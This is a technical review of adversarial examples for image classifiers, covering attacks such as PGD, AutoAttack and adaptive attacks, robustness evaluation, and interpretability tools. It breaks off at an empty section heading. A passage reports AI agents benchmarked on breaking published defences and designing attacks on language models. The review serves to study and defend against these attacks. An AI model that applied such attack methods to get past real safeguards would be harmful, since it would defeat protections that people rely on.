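# Using interpretability to make neural networks robust to adversarial examples

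## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and hidden representations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts that people barely notice, and a network that labeled the original correctly misclassifies the altered copy, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and constructed such inputs for every network they studied. Random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read still left accuracy at 51%, while deliberate changes less than a tenth as large reduced it to zero.

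Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes between input and output, in terms that people can follow. The 2013 paper that named adversarial examples also examined what individual units inside a network respond to, so the two subjects started out together. Looking inside a network may show why tiny changes to its input alter its output. The question here is whether it also shows what to fix.

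### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $f_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label. Ordinary training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

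Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. If some $\delta$ within the budget changes the predicted class, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example.

The subscript $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured. CIFAR-10, the most common test bed, is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 values between 0 and 255. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps on the original scale, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the rescaled values, the attacker can change one value by about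 127 steps and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times that budget, so scores under the two standard budgets are not comparable.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes can fool networks because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of inputs, shifts that are individually invisible add up to a large change in the output. The same reasoning gives a one-step attack, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.

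Real networks are not linear, so one big step often misses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small ones:

1. Start from a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed image.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the limit (the projection).
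5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the random step moves the red value from 120 to 123, and raising it further increases the loss. Steps of 2 take it to 125, 127 and then 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 128. PGD is a white-box attack because it requires the network's weights and gradients.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

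$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images it produces. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions.

Adversarial training with PGD only works if PGD comes close to the true inner maximum. Nothing guarantees that it does, and the evidence is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found many distinct maxima with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Networks trained against the one-step attack with a large perturbation budget overfitted to the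 narrow range of perturbations that attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy (on unaltered test images) and 45.8% robust accuracy (on images attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255). The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy.

### What a hidden representation is

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple nonlinear function. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network has up to 640 channels per stage. All the numbers that an intermediate layer computes for an input form that input's hidden representation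 at that layer.

The output layer takes weighted sums of the last hidden representation, so an attack that changes the predicted class must also change this vector, however small the change to the pixels. Somewhere in the network, a negligible difference in the input becomes large enough to change the prediction, and researchers can in principle look for where this happens.

A single channel or unit may not correspond to one concept, although much work treats it that way. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by collecting the images that most strongly activated a single unit and those that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer (a random weighted mix of all its units). The images within each set shared visible properties, such as a particular stroke in a digit, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds of set apart. They concluded that the information sits in the whole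 space of activations and not in individual units. If that is right, a repair that operates channel by channel may divide the representation in the wrong way.

### Robust and non-robust features

The most influential account of what attacks exploit comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to mean zero and unit variance. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

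$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature predicts the correct label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by perturbing the input. Ordinary training rewards features only for how well they predict the label, so a faint pixel pattern that predicts "cat" reduces the loss as much as an equally predictive pair of ears.

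The experiment behind this account starts by perturbing each training photograph slightly until an ordinarily trained network assigns it to a different, chosen class, then relabeling it as that class. For example, a photograph of a dog may be relabeled "cat", though a person still sees a dog. A new network is then trained from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels and tested on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

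The new network learned to classify normal images even though its training labels looked wrong. When the target classes were picked at random, it reached 63.3% accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on normal data and 10% for guessing. Gabriel Goh showed in a reply that faint traces of robust features in the perturbations can account for a little of that accuracy. The result of the second version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. Its targets followed a fixed rule, so that all dogs became cats, and anything the network learned from the visible dog would lower its accuracy on real photographs. It still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried patterns that help to classify natural images.

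This does not mean that every adversarial example depends on features. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations, built by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a network cannot learn to classify anything. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the word "useful", arguing that truly useful features should support good representations by themselves. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of robust features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

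The disagreement affects how one could make a network robust by editing its internals. If non-robust features are separate from the interpretable ones, one could find and delete them, but if the two are entangled, deleting the non-robust features would damage the features worth keeping. If adversarial examples instead come from bugs in a particular set of weights, cleaning the data would not remove them, so they would need a different fix.

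### How well the best models do

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It scores them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records a lower robust accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack on a model. On its CIFAR-10 list, a network with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255.

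The most robust model on that list is an adversarially trained network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a comparison of 186 robust models, instead ranks first the same network with an added filtering layer called MeanSparse, which has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. However, RobustBench also records an attack tailored to the added layer, which lowers the robust accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network without the layer.

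| Dataset and budget | Leader, clean | Leader, robust | Average clean accuracy lost, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The leading ImageNet model also has a MeanSparse layer, and its 62.12% is an AutoAttack score, so it may well drop too.

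The last column gives Bunzel's estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost by making a model robust, measured as the average gap between robust models and undefended networks of the same architecture. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody has published a clean score for the exact one, so these figures are approximate. When Bunzel compares the robust models with the best undefended network of any kind, the average CIFAR-10 gap grows to 12 points, but that gap also includes the effect of differences in architecture.

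Scale explains much of the progress since 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their leading model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The curves they fitted to many smaller training runs flatten out near 90% robust accuracy. People also level off at about 90% in their small human study, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. The realistic gap is therefore about 16 points, not 26. They estimate that closing it by scale alone would take around 10³⁰ operations, so they call for better algorithms and architectures. Understanding what goes wrong inside the network could, in principle, help researchers find them.

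### From diagnosis to remedy

Using interpretability to make a network robust to adversarial examples takes three steps. First, a researcher diagnoses how attacks affect a hidden representation, and might find that they push a few channels far outside their usual range. The researcher then changes the network, for example by reweighting those channels, adding a penalty to the training loss, inserting a layer or choosing another architecture. Finally, the researcher tests the changed network against an attacker who knows about the change. The change can fail this test even if the diagnosis was correct.

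It helps to separate two claims that are often made together. The first is that robust networks are easier to interpret. This claim has decent support. The input gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look to people like parts of the object (perceptually aligned gradients), and Ilyas and colleagues derived a version of this effect for a simple problem with two Gaussian classes.

But there are limits to how human-like these networks are. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made using it. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched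 exactly one classifier in the pair, but the even split shows that none of the four was reliably closer to people than the others. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

The other claim is that making a network interpretable makes it robust. This does not follow from the first, because adversarial training could produce both properties without either causing the other. Ilyas and colleagues used a hidden representation to train a fairly robust classifier, but the representation came from a network that adversarial training had already made robust. They built new training images that matched the originals only in that network's last hidden layer, then trained the classifier on those images in the ordinary way.

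They are also sceptical of explanations that are tidied up afterwards for human readers. Such an explanation hides non-robust features that the network still uses, so it is unfaithful and offers no protection. They think human preferences have to be introduced during training. Evidence for the second claim would therefore have to come from a network that was altered in response to a diagnosis, and that network would have to outperform the same network trained the same way without the alteration.

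## How robustness is tested, and why a defence needs attacks built against it

A comparison between an altered network and its unaltered version is only as reliable as the attack used to test them. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the attack failed. An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or because the search missed one, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A change to the network can therefore raise the score by making adversarial examples harder to find, without removing them.

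### Gradient masking in numbers

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It can happen by accident if a network's outputs are large.

A classifier's last layer computes one raw score per class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Take a toy classifier with two classes, cat and dog, and let $m$ be the cat logit minus the dog logit. For a photograph of a cat, the standard cross-entropy loss and its gradient with respect to pixel value $x_i$ are

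$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose $m$ is 10, and moving any of the 3,072 pixel values one step in its harmful direction lowers $m$ by 0.001. Moving all of them 4 steps, half the usual budget, lowers $m$ by about 12.3, and the classifier labels the image "dog". PGD can find this change even though the fraction in the gradient is only about 0.000045, because it uses only the gradient's sign.

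Multiplying both logits by 20 leaves every prediction and every adversarial example unchanged. But $m$ becomes 200 and the fraction becomes about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can hold (about 10⁻⁴⁵). The computer rounds it to zero, so PGD never moves and the researcher records the image as robust. A random start doesn't help, because random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out and typically shift $m$ by only about 5.

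In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work much better. An attack on the cross-entropy loss left the network at 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. Their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

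### What AutoAttack runs

That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed so that nobody has to tune an attack by hand. It has four parts:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, aiming in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
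- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes and checks the network's output, up to 5,000 times per image.

The basic form of the DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j \,-\, z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 20 multiplies the top and bottom alike, so large outputs can no longer flatten the gradient. The difference can be enormous. On one network in Croce and Hein's tests, APGD-CE left 89.48% accuracy and APGD-DLR left 0.00%.

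AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. If one attack fools the model on images 1 to 3 out of ten and another fools it on images 3 to 5, accuracy is 70% under each attack alone but 50% when both are counted.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of them.

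AutoAttack's developers call it a minimal test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It is a fixed program, so it doesn't adapt to a detector or to a layer that blocks gradients. For defences with random components, the developers had to modify it by hand, averaging gradients over 20 runs and dropping FAB, one of its component attacks. AutoAttack also somewhat overestimated the robustness of the network with the MeanSparse layer, as the attack tailored to that layer showed.

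### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works. Many of the techniques for building such attacks come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

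One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass, but computed gradients in the backward pass through a smooth ramp that resembles it. They called this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, and it cut accuracy from 50% to 0% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Using the ramp in both passes worked far less well, because the attacker is then optimising against a different network.

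Random components call for averaging. If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each image, the gradient from a single draw may point the wrong way for the next one, so the attacker estimates the gradient of the expected output:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

One ICLR defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they called an attack over many more random draws "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over draws reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

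An attacker can also compute perturbations on a simpler copy of the network, without the part that obstructs gradients, and apply them to the defended one. One defence combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, and its designers' own direct attack left it with 80% accuracy. Perturbations computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network, without any gradients from the defended one, reduced that to 67%. An attack using the differentiable stand-in reduced it to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. Adding the encoding reduced robustness because the network had trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for a strong one.

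Changing the loss helps with more than oversized logits. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that many evaluations used a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so an attack could maximise the loss without fooling the defence. They recommend losses for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. Against a detector, they often use feature matching. The attacker picks a clean image from another class and searches for a perturbation that gives the attacked image nearly the same hidden representation at some inner layer, so a detector that uses that layer can hardly distinguish the two images.

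It is best to try several of these attacks and, as AutoAttack does, count the defence as failing on an image if any one of them succeeds.

By 2020, the advice to use adaptive attacks had spread. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defences were evaluated this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, including k-winners-take-all, which keeps only a layer's largest outputs, and broke all thirteen. Most added no robustness. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and they used only known techniques. Designers often mistakenly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

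Adversarial training has held up under this testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and does not protect against kinds of perturbation it was not trained on.

### Recognising a weak evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
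- Attacks without access to gradients do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based search finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attacker's success rate.

Each of the five is a result that a working attack could hardly produce. With an unlimited budget, for example, the attacker can replace the cat with a dog, so a working attack should always succeed. But the absence of all five proves little. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers still started to treat it as a sufficient test, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) then showed that it misses some cases.

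A more demanding check is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this as follows:

1. Take a test image and generate random variants of it, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Run them all through the network, without its output layer, and collect the last hidden representations.
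3. Train a new two-class output layer to separate the inner variants from the boundary variants. If it cannot do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attack this modified network, starting from the original image, with the same attack that the defence's designers used.

Every boundary variant is now an adversarial example by construction, so a sound attack should almost always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of images. They also try random guessing with about as many attempts as the attack makes, because a test that guessing can pass is too easy to be informative.

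They applied the test to thirteen published defences that they or others had since broken, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. In one case, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time because a bug in the evaluation code let some of the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Freezing those statistics and using more PGD steps raised the test score to 100% and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

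Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the detector misses the planted examples. In the second, it catches them, and the attacker's goal is to trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should fail the other. One detector's original evaluation failed both, with scores of 26% and 63%. Zimmermann and colleagues then attacked the detector with feature matching, and robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

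A sound evaluation must pass the test, but a flawed one can pass too. One flawed evaluation passed because its error lay outside the attack. The code pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistake on images it had already misclassified. Components of AutoAttack later broke two other defences, but even these attacks failed the test. They had greatly reduced the defences' measured robustness, but a better-suited attack might reduce it further.

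### Attacks through the hidden layers

Attackers can use hidden representations too. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) froze the defended network and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its blocks of layers. In a first experiment, they ran PGD against one of these classifiers and ignored the network's real output. The resulting images often fooled the whole network, even when it had withstood ordinary PGD.

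The full attack combines the real output with one hidden layer. If $z_o$ and $z_h$ are the logits from the two classifiers, and $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_h$ are their margins (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit), the attack raises the cross-entropy loss of

$$(1-w)\,\frac{z_o}{\sigma_o} + w\,\frac{z_h}{\sigma_h}$$

Dividing by the margins keeps the gradient from vanishing, as in the DLR loss. The attacker tries several values of the weight $w$. The hidden term drops out once the perturbation fools the hidden classifier. In most networks, the second-to-last block was the weakest.

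Yu and colleagues compared LAFEAT with AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 defences. LAFEAT left lower accuracy on all of them and needed less computation in the worst case. The difference in accuracy was under 0.2 percentage points for twelve defences and above one point for only three. In the most extreme case, LAFEAT reduced a network's reported robust accuracy of 77.68% to 0.22%, but AutoAttack had already reduced it to 1.35%. So earlier attacks' failure to use hidden layers was not the main reason these defences had looked strong. Still, when the researchers switched LAFEAT's components on and off, adding the hidden layer always lowered accuracy more than adding any other component.

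They also used the hidden classifiers for defence, adding them during adversarial training so that the network learned to protect its hidden layers as well. Robust accuracy under their attack rose from 41.05% to 41.26%, and clean accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

### Automating the attacker

Adaptive attacks take expert time to build, which is one reason so many defences are not tested against a good one. Auto-ART, an open-source toolkit that Talluri (2026) describes in *AUTO-ART*, automates part of the work. It first screens a network for gradient masking and estimates the network's robustness from how well its hidden representations separate the classes, about 30 times faster than a full evaluation. It then uses a record of earlier results to choose from more than 50 attacks under several norms.

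When the screen flagged a configuration on the RobustBench leaderboard, it was right 92% of the time, but this figure does not show how many masked networks it missed. The quick estimate's ranking of models had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly nine in ten pairs of models. Testing under several norms revealed a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness on leading models, which a leaderboard with one norm cannot show. Auto-ART still chooses its attacks from a catalogue, so a defence with an unfamiliar mechanism may need an attack that the catalogue lacks.

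AI agents could in principle write that attack. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the code of published defences and asked them to break each one. Of the 75 implementations, 24 come from a self-study course that rewrote known defences to be easy to analyse, and 51 are researchers' original, often messy code. A defence counts as broken if the attack pushes its robust accuracy below half of its clean accuracy. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the original ones. Claude Opus 4 broke only slightly more of the course defences than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 (79% against 75%), but more than twice as many of the original ones (30% against 13%).

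In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) traced where an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the 51 real defences. It got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable and broke 11. Some failures were mundane, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow. In other cases, the gradients could be computed but didn't help the attack, a long-standing problem that the agent never diagnosed.

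The published scores come from models from 2025 or earlier and probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. In the earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so price is now a weak reason to skip one. But the best ensemble failed on 63% of the real defences, including some that people had already broken, so an expert may still break a defence that such an agent could not.

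## What probes and similarity measures find inside attacked networks

Attacking a network shows how often it fails, but not where inside it the failure begins. To locate that point, researchers compare the network's hidden representations of clean images with those of attacked copies. The answer depends partly on which of several tools they use for the comparison.

### Reading a layer with a linear probe

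A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on one layer's hidden representation while the network itself stays fixed. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the vector that layer $\ell$ computes for image $x$. A linear probe turns it into class probabilities using a matrix of weights $W_\ell$ and a vector of offsets $b_\ell$:

$$p_\ell(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_\ell\, h_\ell(x) + b_\ell\big)$$

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear classifier probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and found that the classes become easier to separate with each layer.

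High accuracy from a linear probe shows that weighted sums of the layer's values are enough to tell the classes apart, but low accuracy does not show that the information is missing. Suppose two units each output +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the image shows a cat exactly when the two outputs match. The units fully determine the label, but no linear probe can classify more than 75% of the images correctly. A nonlinear probe could reach 100%, but it would be computing part of the answer itself. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that researchers disagree about which kind to use. Some prefer the simplest probe, so that they can attribute success to the representation, while others prefer the most expressive one, because a weak probe underestimates how much information the layer contains.

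Probes cannot show whether a network uses the information they find. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) gives an example from attacked images. If an attacker alters a photograph of a car so that the network outputs "tortoise", the intermediate layers mostly do not come to resemble those for a tortoise. Attacks barely reduced the accuracy of classification from the intermediate layers, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the very last layers. The intermediate layers still contained the information needed for the right answer, but the final layers did not use it.

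That result holds for attacks aimed at the final output. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, used an even simpler readout on adversarially trained networks. They averaged each class's training representations at a layer and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. The readout's accuracy rose with depth until it roughly matched the network's own accuracy. Under LAFEAT, an attack that also targets hidden layers, the two accuracies no longer converged. An intermediate layer may therefore look undisturbed only because the attack did not target it.

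### Comparing whole representations

A probe tests only for class information, while a similarity measure compares everything a layer computes. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, is one of the most widely used similarity measures, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025).

Take $n$ images and write their representations as the rows of a matrix $X$. Write the representations to be compared as the rows of $Y$. These can come from another layer, another network or attacked copies of the same images. The $n \times n$ matrix $K = XX^\top$ then records how similar each pair of images is in the first representation, and $L = YY^\top$ does the same for the second. After centring both matrices to remove the effect of the average representation, which gives $\bar K$ and $\bar L$, CKA is

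$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L\rangle_F}{\|\bar K\|_F\,\|\bar L\|_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and each norm is the square root of the sum of that matrix's squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices and lies between 0 and 1.

CKA compares the pattern of similarities among images and ignores where the images lie, so a high value does not guarantee correct predictions. Suppose one unit outputs +1 for two cats and −1 for two dogs. If an attack moves one cat to −1, CKA between the clean and attacked outputs falls to 1/3. If the attack instead moves both cats to −1 and both dogs to +1, CKA stays at 1, although the output for every image now has the wrong sign.

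*Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) used CKA to compare each network's representations of clean and attacked images. The two sets differed strongly after standard training. After adversarial training, they were similar in the early layers but diverged in the final one. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found the same contrast between standard and adversarially trained networks, regardless of the learning scheme.

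CKA can show strong differences between a standard network's representations of clean and attacked images even when a probe can still recover the right class from intermediate layers. This is because CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which representations vary most, while a probe needs only some directions that separate the classes and can ignore disturbance in the rest. Neither comparison shows how adversarial training keeps the representations stable. Training on attacked images with their correct labels already rewards a network for treating clean and attacked versions alike, so stability may be a by-product of robustness.

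### Turning representations back into images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, asked which images a network represents in the same way. Let $R(x)$ be the last hidden representation of image $x$. They started from one image, $x_1$, and adjusted its pixels until its representation matched that of an unrelated image, $x_2$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

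With a standard network, the result still looked like $x_1$ to people, even though its representation was close to that of $x_2$. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembled $x_2$.

Engstrom and colleagues also visualised components of the representation by changing an image's pixels to increase one component at a time. In adversarially trained networks, this produced recognisable patterns without the extra constraints on the image that standard networks usually need.

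*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) likewise found that standard networks agreed with human perception considerably less than networks produced by several kinds of adversarial training. Stronger hand-designed image augmentation, such as blurring and colour changes, did not close the gap for standard networks. These results support the claim that robust networks are easier to interpret, but leave open whether making a representation easier to invert would make a network robust.

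### Concept units under attack

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a way to name single units, meaning channels in a convolutional layer, by comparing them with concepts that people recognise. In the version that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, it works as follows:

1. Find the image regions where the unit's activation is in its top 1%.
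2. Use a separate segmentation model to mark where each of 1,825 concepts, such as "snow", appears.
3. For each concept, divide the area that both regions share by the area that at least one of them covers. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU.

They count any IoU above 4% as a match, which is a low bar. Their "airplane" unit has an IoU of 9.0%, though it separated airplanes from other ImageNet classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that few units pass even the 4% threshold, and that naming a unit does not show what it does in the network.

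Bau and colleagues tested the role of individual units by removing them from a scene classifier. The four units in a 512-unit layer that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting those four to zero reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell by less than one percentage point.

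They then attacked a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active where the photograph showed none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original and target classes.

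Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, found a similar pattern in another network. When an attack changed the network's label from "table lamp" to "studio couch", units associated with lamps in the last convolutional layer became less active and those associated with sofas became more active. The researchers also ranked units by how much an attack changed the regions where each unit was active. The most sensitive units matched human concepts better than randomly chosen units did, especially in deep layers. The researchers suggested masking the sensitive units that favour the target class and reported a preliminary gain in robustness.

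In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) questioned whether units that seem to detect objects actually do. They built 500,000 attacked images, ten for each ImageNet validation image, and collected the ones that activated each unit most. A unit that responded to bird heads in ordinary photographs also responded to attacked images of other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. It did not respond to attacked images of real birds. The more specific a unit's concept seemed on clean images, the more closely its response to attacked images followed the attacker's target class instead of the visible content.

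The two accounts differ mainly in how they label the unit. The label "snow" describes when the unit responds to ordinary photographs, but an attacker can produce the same response without snow. A unit may also represent several overlapping features (superposition), in which case one label would not cover them all. Strengthening the snow unit would therefore not restore reliable evidence of snow. The unit's position in the network also matters. Bau and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer, where an attack that turns "ski resort" into "bedroom" almost has to change the units those classes depend on. The change they saw may be a late effect of a failure that began several layers earlier.

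### Scoring the response to an unseen class

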